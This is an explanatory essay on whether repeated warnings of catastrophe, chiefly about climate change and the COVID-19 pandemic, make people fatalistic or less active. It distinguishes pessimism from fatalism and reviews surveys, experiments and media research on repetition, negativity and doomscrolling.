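# Pessimism, Fatalism and Public Engagement: What Repeated Warnings of Catastrophe Do to People

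## What separates pessimism, fatalism and warning?

Since the middle of the twentieth century, scientists, activists and journalists have warned the public of catastrophes including nuclear war, overpopulation, pandemics, climate change and, most recently, artificial intelligence. Psychologists and communication researchers study how these warnings affect people. Some people change their habits or join a campaign, some feel dread for an evening and then carry on as before, and some conclude that nothing they do matters. Writers on the subject often use "pessimism", "fatalism" and "doomism" interchangeably, which causes part of the disagreement over whether warnings do harm.

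### The terms

Pessimism is the expectation that things will probably go badly. Fatalism is the belief that one's own actions, or everybody's actions together, make little or no difference to the outcome. A warning is a claim that something bad will happen unless people act.

In an imaginary town beside a river that floods, Vera thinks a ruinous flood is 95 per cent likely in the next ten years if the council leaves the levee as it is, and 20 per cent likely if the council raises it. She gives the council a one in five chance of raising it, so her overall forecast is 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 20 = 80 per cent. She is a pessimist, but she collects signatures for a higher levee. Her neighbour Tomas puts the chance of a flood at 10 per cent whether or not the council raises the levee, and he does not campaign. He is much more optimistic than Vera, but he is a fatalist because he thinks the council's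 choice makes no difference. The town's engineer tells a public meeting that the river will come over the bank unless the council pays for the work. This is a warning, and it does not commit her to an overall forecast. She may well expect the council to pay.

Vera sees a gap of 75 points between acting and not acting, and Tomas sees none. Psychologists call Vera's belief that action works efficacy, and they distinguish three kinds. Self-efficacy is her confidence that she can knock on doors and get signatures, response efficacy is her confidence that a higher levee keeps the water out, and collective efficacy is her belief that the townspeople together can get it built. People can lose one of these beliefs and keep the others, so a resident who trusts levees but has given up on the council is a fatalist about politics but not about engineering.

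Another neighbour might stay at home because 10 per cent sounds low. That is complacency, but to an observer it looks just like fatalism. The climate questionnaire in *From eco-consciousness to apathy* has separate scores for doom, for apathy (which may come from indifference or scepticism) and for withdrawal, in which people avoid the subject because it overwhelms them. Any of these can keep people away from a public meeting.

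Sliding from Vera's forecast to Tomas's belief is an old mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fatalism* sets out the ancient version, the Idle Argument. Either it is fated that you will recover from your illness or it is fated that you will not; in both cases the outcome is the same whether or not you call a doctor; so calling one is futile. The Stoic Chrysippus replied that you may be fated to recover as a result of seeing the doctor. His reply works for probabilities too. Vera's 80 per cent already contains her guess about what the council and its petitioners will do, so she can't use the figure as a reason to stop petitioning. (Philosophers also use "fatalism" for a stronger thesis, that nobody can ever do anything other than what they actually do. The everyday sense is the one that matters here.)

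Well-read people also confuse pessimism with fatalism. Noam Chomsky once offered a choice between optimism and pessimism, which for him meant to "give up, and help ensure that the worst will happen". The philosopher Mara van der Lugt quotes this in *Pessimism* and objects that Albert Camus, a central figure in the pessimist tradition, was also one of the most politically committed philosophers. Her notion of pessimism is broader than a forecast, since it concerns the place of suffering in life and often has nothing to do with the future. But her conclusion in *Hopeful Pessimism* (2025), that we should avoid fatalism but not pessimism, also applies to pessimistic forecasts.

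Doomism is the fatalistic belief that a particular catastrophe is coming and that it is too late to prevent it. The linguists Johnstone and Stickles (2024) define climate doomism in nearly these words in *Navigating the climate change minefield*. Doomism is harder to measure than to define. They counted survey respondents as doomist if they felt high urgency but doubted either that society will deal with the problem or that their own actions can matter. Vera would count as a doomist because she thinks the matter is urgent and doubts the council, yet she is out every Saturday with a clipboard. This method therefore groups fatalists with pessimists who may be working hard on the problem.

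### Mann and Thunberg

Critics of doom narratives, the recurring public stories in which catastrophe is near or certain, argue that these stories make people fatalistic and that fatalism leads to inaction. Michael Mann, a climate scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, has made this argument for years. In July 2017 *New York Magazine* published "The Uninhabitable Earth", David Wallace-Wells's article on how bad warming could get. In *Fear Won't Save Us*, Mann (2017) objected to the article's "doomist framing" and argued that overstating the science makes the problem look unsolvable. The same week the *Washington Post* ran a piece of his, which the *News, Interviews & Commentaries* page on his website lists as "Doomsday scenarios are as harmful as climate change denial". Mann went further in his 2021 book. In a passage quoted by Johnstone and Stickles, he wrote that doomism is arguably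 "a greater threat to climate action than outright denial", because people who think catastrophe is inevitable have no reason to do anything.

Mann makes one claim about the climate and another about people, and they need separate evidence. The climate is his own field. *Forget 'doomers.' Warming can be stopped, top climate scientist says* (Harvard Gazette, 2024) reports an April 2024 talk at Harvard in which he rebutted the belief that methane from thawing permafrost has already made extinction-level warming unavoidable. He was more careful about people than his headlines are, saying that doomism "potentially leads us down a path of inaction". He added that bad actors spread it deliberately to sideline the people most likely to campaign. That may be true, but polluters could still be wrong about whether it works.

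Greta Thunberg, the Swedish activist who became the face of the school strikes for the climate, took what sounds like the opposite line. At Davos in January 2019, she said, "I don't want you to be hopeful. I want you to panic." She wanted her audience to feel the fear she felt every day and then to act, and she said there was "still time to turn everything around" (Thunberg, 2019, *Address at World Economic Forum*). Three months later, she agreed with politicians who had told her that panic never leads to anything good, but made an exception for people whose house is on fire (Thunberg, 2019, *Speech at the European Parliament*). At Davos the following year, she said leaders avoid the facts because they think people will find them depressing and give up, but "You're the ones who are giving up." She also joked that nobody need worry about her telling people to panic, since in her experience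 "it doesn't lead to anything" (Thunberg, 2020, *Our house is still on fire and you're fuelling the flames*).

Thunberg's side of the argument is that calm makes people complacent, and that alarm has moved people to act before. In her 2020 speech she blames empty promises, which give the impression that somebody is already doing enough. Van der Lugt makes the more general point that people who are sure things will turn out fine whatever they do will do nothing either. As evidence that alarm can move people, Thunberg could point in April 2019 to the school strikers, whom she counted in the millions.

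Strictly speaking, Mann's charge doesn't apply to Thunberg, because her warnings were conditional. New Humanist's *Why pessimists are best at finding hope in the darkness*, a review of van der Lugt's book, treats Thunberg as a pessimist who acts. But in her European Parliament speech, she describes an irreversible chain reaction that will most likely end civilisation, and the "unless" comes only in the next sentence. A journalist who quotes just the first sentence turns a warning into a prophecy. The Claremont Review of Books' *Technology Philosophy and Faith* quotes Hans Jonas, a philosopher of technology, who insisted on the difference: "The prophecy of doom is made to avert its coming". Jonas thought it unjust to mock alarmists afterwards because things had not turned out so badly.

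Mann and Thunberg do differ over thresholds. Thunberg said in 2019 that either the world prevents 1.5 degrees of warming or it doesn't, with no grey areas. Mann compares warming to walking out onto a minefield, where every further step adds risk. In his 2024 talk he still held that it was not too late to stay below 1.5 degrees and that the obstacles were entirely political. By September 2026 the United Nations was warning that current policies lead to at least 1.8 degrees, as Living on Earth's *Alarming Global Temperature Rise* (2026) reported. Both statements can be true, since Mann was describing what people could do and the United Nations was describing where current policies lead. But now that the world looks likely to miss the target, a person who sees 1.5 degrees as all or nothing has grounds to think it is all over, while a person who shares Mann's view still has reason to prevent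 further warming.

### From message to habit

The idea that "doom breeds inaction" is too broad to test all at once because it links several claims, any one of which could be false while the others are true.

1. Exposure. People have to meet the message, and more than once if repetition is the worry.
2. Belief. They have to accept it, including the part about its being too late. Someone who takes away only "this is very bad" has become a pessimist at most.
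3. Feeling. The belief has to produce an emotion, and which emotion may matter a great deal. *Disentangling Climate Worry and Psychological Distress* suggests that worry about the consequences of the crisis may spur people on, while worry that nobody can prevent it may numb them.
4. Efficacy. The belief, or the feeling, has to weaken people's sense that action works.
5. Behaviour. They then have to do less of something in particular: vote, donate, protest, insulate the house.
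6. Habit. The change has to outlast the week.

Researchers usually test one or two of the links between warnings and behaviour and assume the rest. Johnstone and Stickles had 1,542 Americans read a paragraph that described climate change as a cliff edge or a minefield, and measured urgency, feasibility and agency. In their summary they state flatly that doomism produces inaction, but they later concede that more work is needed to connect doomism with what people do about the climate.

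Fatalism may lead people to act less, but some people may also become fatalistic because they would rather not act. Hayes and Clerk (2021), in *Fatalism in the Early Days of the COVID-19 Pandemic*, cite work suggesting that people sometimes want to feel helpless because it excuses inaction and calms them. Their own data fit the calming effect, since more fatalistic people reported less fear, though they also reported more depression.

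### Reading the evidence

The easiest evidence to collect comes from surveys that ask many people, once, how they feel and what they do. Saalwirth (2026), in *Motivated by worry, burdened by hopelessness*, ran two in Germany, with 339 and 313 adults. People who worried more about the environment reported more climate-friendly behaviour. Hopelessness, which Saalwirth defines as negative expectations together with helplessness and blocked goals, showed no association with behaviour, though Saalwirth had predicted that hopeless people would do less. Surveys that ask people only once can't establish whether the worry or the behaviour came first. Worry may lead people to cycle to work, or cycling to work may bring them into contact with others who worry.

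Researchers express such associations as a correlation, r, which runs from −1 to 1. At 0, knowing one score doesn't help in guessing the other. The standard deviation is the typical distance of scores from their average, and r is how many standard deviations one score tends to change when the other rises by one standard deviation. Among Hayes and Clerk's participants, fatalism about the pandemic and the intention to support measures such as distancing had a very strong correlation of −0.78.

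An experiment can establish the order of events. On 27 March 2020, Hayes and Clerk recruited 1,025 Americans online, kept the 851 who passed their checks, and randomly assigned them to three groups. One group read an essay that opened with the death toll and then argued that the coronavirus was unstoppable and should be left to run its course. The second read the same opening, followed by an argument that distancing worked and would buy time for a vaccine. The third read nothing. Everyone then answered 16 questions on fatalism and 11 on their intentions.

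The effect size d is the difference between two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations. A d of about 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. With two equal groups, these correspond to an r of about 0.1 and 0.24. The fatalistic essay raised fatalism by d = 0.17, or just under a fifth of a point on a seven-point scale. At that size, a randomly chosen reader of the essay would be more fatalistic than a randomly chosen non-reader about 55 times in 100, compared with 50 if the essay had no effect. The optimistic essay lowered fatalism by d = 0.22.

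Oddly, the optimistic essay raised intentions by 0.21, but the fatalistic essay left them unchanged (d = 0.00). If the correlation of −0.78 between fatalism and intentions were entirely causal, a rise of 0.17 in fatalism should have cut intentions by about 0.13. The experiment shows no sign of such a drop, but it can't rule one out, because the margin of error for groups of this size is roughly 0.17 either way. The correlation is also probably inflated, because the two questionnaires partly measured the same opinion. One of the fatalism items was "Social distancing is NOT a good way to fight covid-19", and people who agree with that are unlikely to plan to keep their distance. In addition, the comparison group read nothing, so the frightening opening could have made readers more cautious while the rest of the essay made them less so.

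Even a well-designed experiment of this kind measures only the effect of one essay over the next few minutes. To study slower effects, researchers need a panel study, which surveys the same people repeatedly over months or years, as the UK Household Longitudinal Study does. If people's fatalism rises one year and their volunteering falls the next, that is some evidence that fatalism reduces volunteering, though something else, such as losing a job, could have caused both.

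Historical cases involve whole publics and actions that required some sacrifice, but they have no comparison group. At Harvard, Mann pointed to acid rain, the ozone hole and the Cuyahoga River in Cleveland, which was once so polluted that it periodically caught fire. Governments dealt with each by law or treaty, and he hoped the examples would energise young people who might otherwise feel helpless. Thunberg's side could cite the same cases, since a burning river is alarming, and there is no way to know whether governments would have acted if news coverage had been calmer.

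People don't always do what they say they will. Agreeing with "I plan to keep my distance from others" takes little effort and makes a good impression. Saalwirth's respondents reported how often they already did certain things, which is better evidence of behaviour but still depends on memory and candour. Circumstances can also override intentions. In March 2020, with schools and businesses shut, a fatalist may have stayed at home because there was nowhere to go, while a warehouse worker who wanted to keep their distance went in every morning. A donation out of a participant's own payment, or a vote in the official turnout record, is therefore stronger evidence than agreement with a survey statement, even if the effect on it is smaller.

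## How common is fatalism, and do fatalists do less?

Far more people worry about climate change than think it is too late to do anything about it. The gap is easiest to see in the United States, where several recent polls have covered the subject. For *Climate Change in the American Mind* (2026), the Yale Program on Climate Change Communication and George Mason University asked 1,068 adults in April 2026 how worried they were. For an earlier round, George Mason University's *Climate Change in the American Mind* (2025), the same team asked 1,040 adults whether they felt hopeless and whether it was too late to act. For *Americans Are Increasingly Pessimistic About Avoiding the Worst Effects of Climate Change*, Kennedy and Pula (2026) asked 3,524 adults what they expected governments to do. YouGov's *Americans are more likely to think climate change will be harmful* reports a December 2025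 poll of 1,126 citizens, and Ipsos' *People and Climate Change* (2026) covers 31 countries, with 1,001 American respondents.

| What Americans said | Share | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| At least "somewhat worried" about global warming | 66% | Yale Program on Climate Change Communication and George Mason University, April 2026 |
| Countries will not do enough to avoid the worst effects | about 60% | Kennedy and Pula, March 2026 |
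| I will see catastrophic impacts in my lifetime | 47% | YouGov, December 2025 |
| "The actions of a single individual won't make any difference" | 44% | George Mason University, May 2025 |
| I feel hopeless about it (very or moderately) | 34% | George Mason University, May 2025 |
| It is likely to cause human extinction | 25% | YouGov, December 2025 |
| It is "beyond our control" and too late to do anything | 21% | Ipsos, early 2026 |
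| It is "already too late to do anything" | 16% | George Mason University, May 2025 |
| It is already too late to avoid the worst effects | 9% | YouGov, December 2025 |

The 60 per cent who expect countries to fall short are pessimists like Vera. Among Democrats, this share rose from 51 per cent in 2022 to 69 per cent in 2026. During that period, the Trump administration left international climate agreements and weakened limits on power plant emissions. Yet 92 per cent of Democrats in the same survey wanted the United States to take part in international climate efforts, and 87 per cent thought the federal government was doing too little. Most Democrats were therefore pessimistic, but very few were fatalistic, at least about policy.

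The 44 per cent who say one person makes no difference are harder to classify. Some may mean only that one household's emissions are a tiny part of the total, and they can consistently believe that laws work. Among the Americans who told Kennedy and Pula that climate change is doing at least some harm, most thought the federal government and large companies could do a lot about it, and far fewer thought ordinary people could. *Estimating the impacts of climate distress amongst an Australian youth population* found similar doubt among young Australians, 91 per cent of whom were worried about the effects of climate change and 71.5 per cent of whom did not believe their own actions were making a difference. Doubt about what one person can achieve is common, but it is a much weaker belief than doomism.

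### How many think it is too late?

The last three rows of the table range from 9 to 21 per cent in the same country within a year. YouGov's statement, that it is too late to avoid the worst, should have attracted the most people, because anyone who thinks it is too late to do anything must also believe it. It attracted the fewest, probably because of the question format. The other two pollsters read out a statement and asked people whether they agreed, and some people tend to agree with whatever is put to them. YouGov's respondents had to pick the closest of several views, and 40 per cent picked the one saying that drastic change could still prevent the worst.

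None of the three questions measures fatalism alone. A person may think the worst is now unavoidable and still want to prevent other harms. People who think the warming is natural, as 22 per cent of Americans did in the Pew survey, are also likely to choose "beyond our control", though they are closer to sceptics than to doomists. A fair guess is that between one in ten and one in five Americans are doomists about the climate, with the lower end more likely.

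Across all 31 countries, 25 per cent agreed with the Ipsos statement and 48 per cent disagreed. In Great Britain, 17 per cent agreed and 57 per cent disagreed. More people agreed than disagreed in only two countries, Japan (33 to 24) and India (62 to 21). *Attitudes toward climate change risk among older people* grouped people aged 50 and over in England by their answers to several questions and labelled 11 per cent of them "risk-aware but fatalistic". In GlobeScan's *Activating Societal Shift*, a survey of 31,960 people in mid-2025, hope was the top-ranked emotion about climate and the environment in four of five world regions, though hopelessness made the top five in three of them.

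It is less clear whether fatalism is growing. In all 26 countries that Ipsos surveyed in both 2021 and 2026, fewer people now agree that individuals who fail to act are failing future generations. Ipsos takes this as a sign of growing powerlessness, but also suggests that people may have decided the duty belongs to governments. Because the question is about duty, the second explanation could account for the drop without any rise in fatalism.

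### "Humanity is doomed"

*Climate anxiety in children and young people* (Hickman, Marks and colleagues, 2021) reports much more alarming figures from a survey of 10,000 people aged 16 to 25, a thousand in each of ten countries. Fifty-nine per cent were very or extremely worried about climate change, 75 per cent said the future was frightening, and 56 per cent said humanity was doomed, with national figures for the last ranging from 42 per cent in Nigeria to 74 per cent in India.

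The way Hickman and colleagues surveyed young people in 2021 makes it doubtful that this group was several times as fatalistic as most national publics in 2026, as it would have been if "doomed" meant "too late to act". They asked, "Does climate change make you think any of the following?", and participants answered yes, no or prefer not to say to seven thoughts, all of them bleak. The researchers acknowledge that yes-or-no answers can exaggerate agreement, although they think the third option reduces the problem.

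Their own tables give a reason to think it did not go away. The participants also said whether climate change made them feel optimistic. In India, 74 per cent said yes to "doomed" and 46 per cent said yes to "optimistic". These add up to 120 per cent, so at least a fifth of the Indian sample must have said yes to both. In the Philippines the overlap was at least 19 per cent. People who are optimistic and think humanity is doomed are using one of those words loosely. (The same readiness to agree may explain some of India's 62 per cent in the Ipsos survey.)

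Respondents who chose "doomed" were probably expressing, in part, anger at governments. Among equally worried young people, those who felt more betrayed by governments also reported more of the bleak thoughts, with a correlation of 0.32. In *Young people feel like they have no future due to climate change*, Hannah Ritchie also notes that people use such words loosely, but she adds that many of the people who write to her really do mean "doomed". We can't tell how many of the survey's 10,000 respondents meant it, because the survey didn't ask whether it was too late. Its closest measures of fatalism are the 51 per cent who felt helpless and the 56 per cent who felt powerless, and people can feel both without having given up.

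### Do fatalists do less?

*I have no future* (2025), a commentary in *Environmental Sociology*, states that doomism produces a despair that undermines action. The most direct evidence for this comes from *Unstoppable climate change?* (Mayer and Smith, 2019), which analysed two surveys with more than 50,000 respondents in 48 countries. Behaviour change and willingness to pay for measures against climate change were higher among people who saw it as dangerous and lower among people who believed it was unstoppable. That belief also weakened the link between seeing the danger and acting on it, so among people who saw the danger, fatalists did less than those who thought the problem could be solved.

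Critics of doom narratives predict this pattern. But "unstoppable" has the same flaw as "beyond our control", since it also describes the view of people who think the climate is changing by itself and see no point in paying to stop it. Mayer and Smith also used a single simple indicator of behaviour, so we can learn little from their result about which acts fatalists skip. Saalwirth's German surveys, which measured hopelessness instead, found no association with behaviour.

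Unlike fatalism, anxiety about the environment is associated with more environmentally friendly behaviour. *How Does Eco-Anxiety Relate to Pro-Environmental Behavior?* (2026), a meta-analysis of 20 studies with 34,206 participants, found an average correlation of 0.24 between the two. This means that about 58 in 100 people with above-average anxiety would also be above average in environmentally friendly behaviour, compared with 50 if the two were unrelated. The correlation was 0.36 for public and collective acts such as activism, and 0.22 for private ones such as saving energy. It was also higher among adults (0.30) than among adolescents (0.18), although the researchers had expected the reverse.

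The correlation varies a lot around this average. The researchers' prediction interval, the range in which the true correlation in a new study would probably fall, runs from −0.22 to 0.61. At the top of that range, anxious people do far more than calm people, and at the bottom they do somewhat less. So a speaker who knows only that an audience is anxious can't be confident that it will act.

The spread may arise because researchers count different feelings as anxiety. A recent study of 418 people in the UK tried to separate some of these feelings. Participants rated how strongly they felt each of ten emotions at that moment, including fear, dread and helplessness, and said how far they supported nine climate policies. They could also do a deliberately dull task, going through pages of numbers and ticking those with an even first digit and an odd second digit. The researchers would have a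 tree planted for each page completed, up to eight pages.

With the other emotions held constant, fear was associated with modestly more support for the policies (0.20 standard deviations) and dread with modestly less (−0.24). The ten emotions together did not predict how many pages people completed. Helplessness, the closest of the ten to fatalism, predicted neither policy support nor work on the task.

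I would not rely much on the contrast between fear and dread, and neither should a campaign, although it is appealing because dread sounds like fear without a way out. The researchers tested ten emotions against three outcomes. Chance alone would produce one or two statistically significant results in those thirty comparisons, and they found three. They also asked about emotions last, after participants had read a text and answered the climate questions, and they asked about feelings in general rather than feelings about the climate.

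Whether people act may depend more on who they think controls the outcome than on how they feel about it. UBC Psychology's press release *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe* describes a survey of 1,409 Americans, nearly a third of whom expected the world to end in their lifetime. Those who thought the end was near and that humans were causing it were more willing to support extreme action against global risks, while those who thought divine forces were in control were less willing to support prevention. Matthew Billet, who led the research, said in the same press release that dread of climate apocalypse undermines young people's motivation, which is hard to reconcile with the finding about people who thought humans were causing the end.

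### Which comes first?

These are all correlations from one-off surveys, so the direction of cause is uncertain. Collective action may correlate more strongly with anxiety because anxiety drives people to join climate groups, or because spending time with other worried people makes activists anxious. Mayer and Smith's results would look the same if many of their fatalists had taken up the belief to excuse doing nothing.

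Something else may also produce both the feeling and the behaviour, and in the United States party politics is an obvious candidate. In the YouGov poll, 36 per cent of Democrats and 9 per cent of Republicans felt distress about climate change, and 58 per cent of Democrats and 16 per cent of Republicans had reconsidered their lifestyle because of it. Suppose that a country were split evenly between the two parties, with these percentages, and that within each party distressed people were no more likely than calm ones to have reconsidered their lifestyle. Overall, 50 per cent of distressed people would still have done so, compared with 33 per cent of the rest, because most distressed people would be Democrats. Party alone would therefore produce a correlation of about 0.14, more than half of the meta-analysis's average.

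The meta-analysis cites one panel study, in which anxiety predicted later behaviour after allowing for earlier behaviour, but with a coefficient of only 0.15.

### Is doomism a delaying tactic?

If fatalists do less, companies that profit from fossil fuels have a motive to encourage fatalism, and Mann believes that bad actors do so on purpose. In 2020 a group of social scientists listed twelve "discourses of climate delay", arguments that accept that climate change is real but justify doing little about it, such as that other countries should go first or that new technology will take care of it. The list includes doomism and the claim that the necessary change is impossible.

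The list sorts arguments by their content, so an exhausted activist and an oil lobbyist who both say it is too late end up in the same category. It therefore can't establish that anyone is spreading doomism in bad faith. Other researchers turned the twelve discourses into 48 survey statements and put them to 1,580 Americans. Beliefs in line with most of the discourses were widespread, and some were more closely tied than others to people's demand for government action. This suggests that arguments for delay have an audience, but it doesn't show where people heard them. Tracing the source would require internal documents, or evidence of payments or coordinated accounts. Historians have found such documents for the older campaign to cast doubt on climate science. Without such evidence, the claim about doomism is an inference from who benefits.

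Some of the loudest doom messages come from people who want more climate policy. Ritchie blames Roger Hallam, a founder of Extinction Rebellion, for telling young people that it is the end, and Rupert Read, a spokesperson for the group, for asking schoolchildren what they would do "if you grow up". Polluters might welcome such messages, but they did not need to write them. It would also be odd for polluters to rely mainly on doomism, because denial still has a larger following than the belief that it is too late. In March 2026, 34 per cent of Americans told Pew either that the warming was mostly natural or that there was no solid evidence of it.

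## Does hearing bad news again and again make people gloomier?

Hayes and Clerk's fatalistic essay about the coronavirus took a few minutes to read and had only a small effect on its readers. Critics of doom narratives worry more about years of headlines than about any one essay. Psychologists and communication researchers have proposed three ways long exposure to bad news could make people more pessimistic. People may believe a claim because they have heard it before, they may think disasters are common because disasters are easy to remember, or they may slowly come to expect the real world to resemble the one on their screens.

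### Familiar claims

Few people know that a giraffe's pregnancy lasts 425 days. People who read this fact and see it again a week later tend to rate it as truer than a similar statement they have never seen. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect, and they usually explain it by ease of reading. The first reading leaves a trace in memory that makes the second easier. True statements are often easier to take in than false ones, so over a lifetime people learn to treat ease as a sign of truth. They don't notice when the ease comes only from repetition.

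Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants. They estimated that repetition makes a statement seem truer by an average of 0.37 standard deviations, after correcting for the fact that small studies are often published only when they find an effect. For news headlines, the figure was 0.17. Researchers usually test trivia that hardly anyone knows, whereas people come to headlines with opinions and some suspicion. "It is too late to stop climate change" is more like a headline than like trivia, so the lower figure is the better guide to the effect of repeating it.

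The effect of repetition was larger when participants simply read the statements the first time (0.47) than when they had to judge whether each one was true (0.10). People scrolling on their phones are probably closer to the first group. General warnings that some statements might be false made no detectable difference. But when participants learned that particular statements were false, repetition made those statements slightly less believable than new ones. If the same holds outside the laboratory, general complaints about "doomers" will do little, but a specific correction, like Mann's rebuttal of the claim about methane, may help considerably if people hear it soon enough.

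Most of these experiments repeat a statement once or twice, far less than a person would hear in ten years of warnings that the planet is dying. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, showed people trivia up to 27 times and asked them a week later what they believed. Belief rose with every increase in repetition, but the second showing added the most and later ones added less and less. Fazio, Pillai and Patel, in *The effects of repetition on belief in naturalistic settings*, found the same curve outside the laboratory, among 435 Americans who received trivia by text message for 15 days. Each doubling of the number of viewings added roughly the same amount of belief, so going from eight to sixteen added about as much as going from one to two.

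If the curve continues this way, someone who has heard a hundred times that humanity is finished would have to hear it another hundred times to gain as much belief as they gained from the second hearing. This is an extrapolation, since Hassan and Barber tested only up to 27 repetitions. But it suggests that repetition matters most for newcomers, such as a thirteen-year-old who has just started following climate news, and hardly at all for veteran campaigners.

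Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021), in *The Trajectory of Truth*, still found the effect a month after people first saw the statements, though Fazio and colleagues note that it was larger within minutes than after days or weeks. Repetition can backfire if people notice it. Hassan and Barber describe an experiment in which a newspaper interview contained the same sentence in praise of microcredit up to seven times. Repetition made the sentence seem truer, but it also made the interview look like an attempt at persuasion, which put readers off.

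*Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims* found that repetition also makes claims that play down climate change more believable, even to people who accept the science. Repeating "it is not too late" should therefore make it more believable, just as repeating "it is too late" does. Whether repetition makes people gloomier depends on which of the two they hear more often.

### Memorable disasters

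Accurate news can also give people too dark a picture of the world. In 1973 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman played people recordings of lists of names. Some lists had 19 famous women and 20 less famous men, and others had the reverse. Most listeners thought that the sex with the famous names was more numerous. Tversky and Kahneman attributed this mistake to availability, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. The habit usually works because common things are easier to recall, but fame, vividness and recent news coverage also make things easier to recall. Plane crashes lead the news for days and safe landings don't, so regular viewers will remember plenty of crashes even if every report is accurate.

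A second text-message experiment offers some evidence that repeated news works like this. In *Repeatedly Encountered Descriptions of Wrongdoing Seem More True but Less Unethical*, Pillai, Fazio and Effron sent 607 Americans headlines about corporate misdeeds, such as a cosmetics company harming animals, over 15 days. On the sixteenth day, participants rated these headlines alongside new ones. They found the misdeeds in the familiar headlines less unusual and thought those headlines more likely to be true, rating them 51 on a scale from 0 to 100, against 47 for the new ones. Every headline they rated was false.

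Availability, the tendency to judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, helps explain fear of recurring disasters but is a poor explanation for fear of unprecedented catastrophes. A person who has watched footage of forty floods in a year may well overestimate how common floods have become, and may then find it easier to believe that worse is coming. But nobody can remember a human extinction, and fewer and fewer people remember a city destroyed by a nuclear weapon. People who judge by remembered examples should therefore underestimate the likelihood of such events, unless films and novels supply the examples.

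### The world on television

In the 1970s the communication scholar George Gerbner and his colleagues began to study how years of watching television affect people's view of the world. Their cultivation theory starts from the fact that television shows far more violence than most viewers encounter in life, and shows it in much the same way on every channel. Someone who watches for hours a day sees thousands of killings on screen but may never have witnessed one in person. When an interviewer asks how likely they are to be attacked, they rely mostly on what they have seen on television, so they give a higher figure than a light viewer would.

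Researchers test this by comparing the beliefs of heavy and light television viewers. *Television, Continuity, and Change* (Hermann, Morgan and Shanahan, 2021) combined five decades of these studies, covering 406 separate samples, and found an average correlation of 0.107 between how much television people watch and how closely their beliefs match its picture of the world. An earlier meta-analysis by Morgan and Shanahan, covering the first twenty years, found 0.09. With a correlation of 0.107, about 53 in 100 people who watch more than average would also hold television's view of the world more strongly than average, compared with 50 if there were no link.

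This small correlation already includes any effect that has built up over time, because most heavy viewers have been heavy viewers for years. It also includes some influence in the other direction, since people who are afraid of the streets stay in and watch television. Most of these studies have measured beliefs about crime and other features of everyday life, not about whether civilisation will last. The best support for the theory is that the effect stayed about the same size through enormous changes in television and how people watched it, which would be surprising if it were an accident of a few surveys.

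### Why there is so much bad news

Repetition and availability make people gloomier only if bad news outnumbers good. Journalists have long assumed that bad news sells better, and the American website Upworthy accidentally produced the best test of this. Between 2013 and 2015, its editors wrote several headlines for the same story, showed them to visitors at random and recorded the clicks. Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023), in *Negativity drives online news consumption*, analysed 12,448 of these experiments, with 53,699 headlines. Because only the wording changed within each experiment, they could separate the effect of negative words on clicks from the effect of bad events.

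In a headline of average length, each negative word, such as "wrong" or "awful", raised the click rate by 2.3 per cent, and each positive word lowered it by 1 per cent. On average, 139 in every 10,000 people who saw a headline clicked on it, so one more negative word would raise that to about 142. No reader would notice the difference, but an editor who tests every headline and keeps the winner will, and after thousands of tests will have a more negative front page without having meant to.

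That hadn't happened at Upworthy, which presented itself as a positive site and used slightly more positive words than negative ones. Words associated with sadness raised clicks and words associated with fear lowered them, the opposite of what Robertson and colleagues had predicted. Doom messages are frightening more or less by definition, so the experiments give little reason to think that doom in particular attracts readers. It may do better when people share articles. *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* covers negative news in general, and Robertson and colleagues suggest that fear and anger may matter more when people choose what to share than what to read. People who don't seek out bad news may therefore still get it from their friends.

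### Doomscrolling and mood

Doomscrolling, the habit of scrolling through one piece of bad news after another, became a common word during the pandemic, and researchers soon began testing what it does to mood. In *Brief exposure to social media during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2021), Kathryn Buchanan and colleagues had people spend two to four minutes with pandemic news, on Twitter in the first experiment and on YouTube in the second. In both experiments, people who saw the news reported less positive feeling than people who saw nothing, and in the second they were also less optimistic. News about acts of kindness during the pandemic didn't have this effect.

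A few minutes of bad news can lower people's mood and make them less hopeful. Finding out whether the drop lasts even a few hours, and whether it grows or shrinks with repeated exposure, requires panel studies, which follow the same people over time.

For *Media exposure to mass violence events can fuel a cycle of distress* (2019), Rebecca Thompson and colleagues tracked 4,165 Americans from just after the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing until after the 2016 massacre at the Pulse nightclub in Orlando. People who took in more coverage of the bombing had more symptoms of post-traumatic stress six months later. Two years after the bombing, those with more symptoms worried more about the future. People who worried more then followed the Orlando coverage more closely and found it more distressing.

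This suggests that bad news can make people gloomier and that gloom can lead them to watch more bad news. But Thompson and colleagues did not assign people to watch different amounts of coverage, so people who were already anxious may have watched more in 2013 and worried more in 2015 because of that anxiety. The findings also may not apply to doom narratives, because mass shootings are sudden and soon over, while the threats in doom narratives are mostly still to come.

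To settle the question, an experiment would need to randomly assign people to more or less bad news for several months and then ask what they expect of the future. Few experiments repeat exposure even for a few weeks. The two text-message studies come closest, but they measured belief in trivia and opinions about companies, not mood or expectations. Such studies are also laborious to run. Fazio and colleagues offered up to ten dollars for two weeks of replies, and 436 of the 576 people who began receiving messages finished. For now, the evidence that years of bad news make people more pessimistic consists of minutes-long experiments, correlations and a handful of panel studies.

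### Are people too gloomy about the trends?

If people see the world as worse than it is, they should be too gloomy about well-documented trends, and many are. In *Factfulness* (2018), the Swedish physician Hans Rosling described a survey of 12,000 people in 14 countries that asked whether the share of humanity living in extreme poverty had almost doubled, stayed about the same or almost halved over the previous twenty years. It had almost halved, but only 7 per cent got it right. Random guessing would have got about a third right, so ignorance alone can't explain the result. Something was pushing most people towards the gloomier answers.

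Mastroianni and Gilbert (2023), in *The illusion of moral decline*, studied one such belief, that people are becoming less honest, kind or decent. They collected 177 questions that pollsters had asked Americans about this between 1949 and 2019. On 84 per cent of the questions, most respondents said that morality was declining. Surveys in 59 other countries gave almost the same result. Mastroianni and Gilbert then looked at questions about the present only, such as whether others had treated the respondent with respect the day before. If behaviour had been getting worse for decades, the answers to these questions should have got worse too, but they had not.

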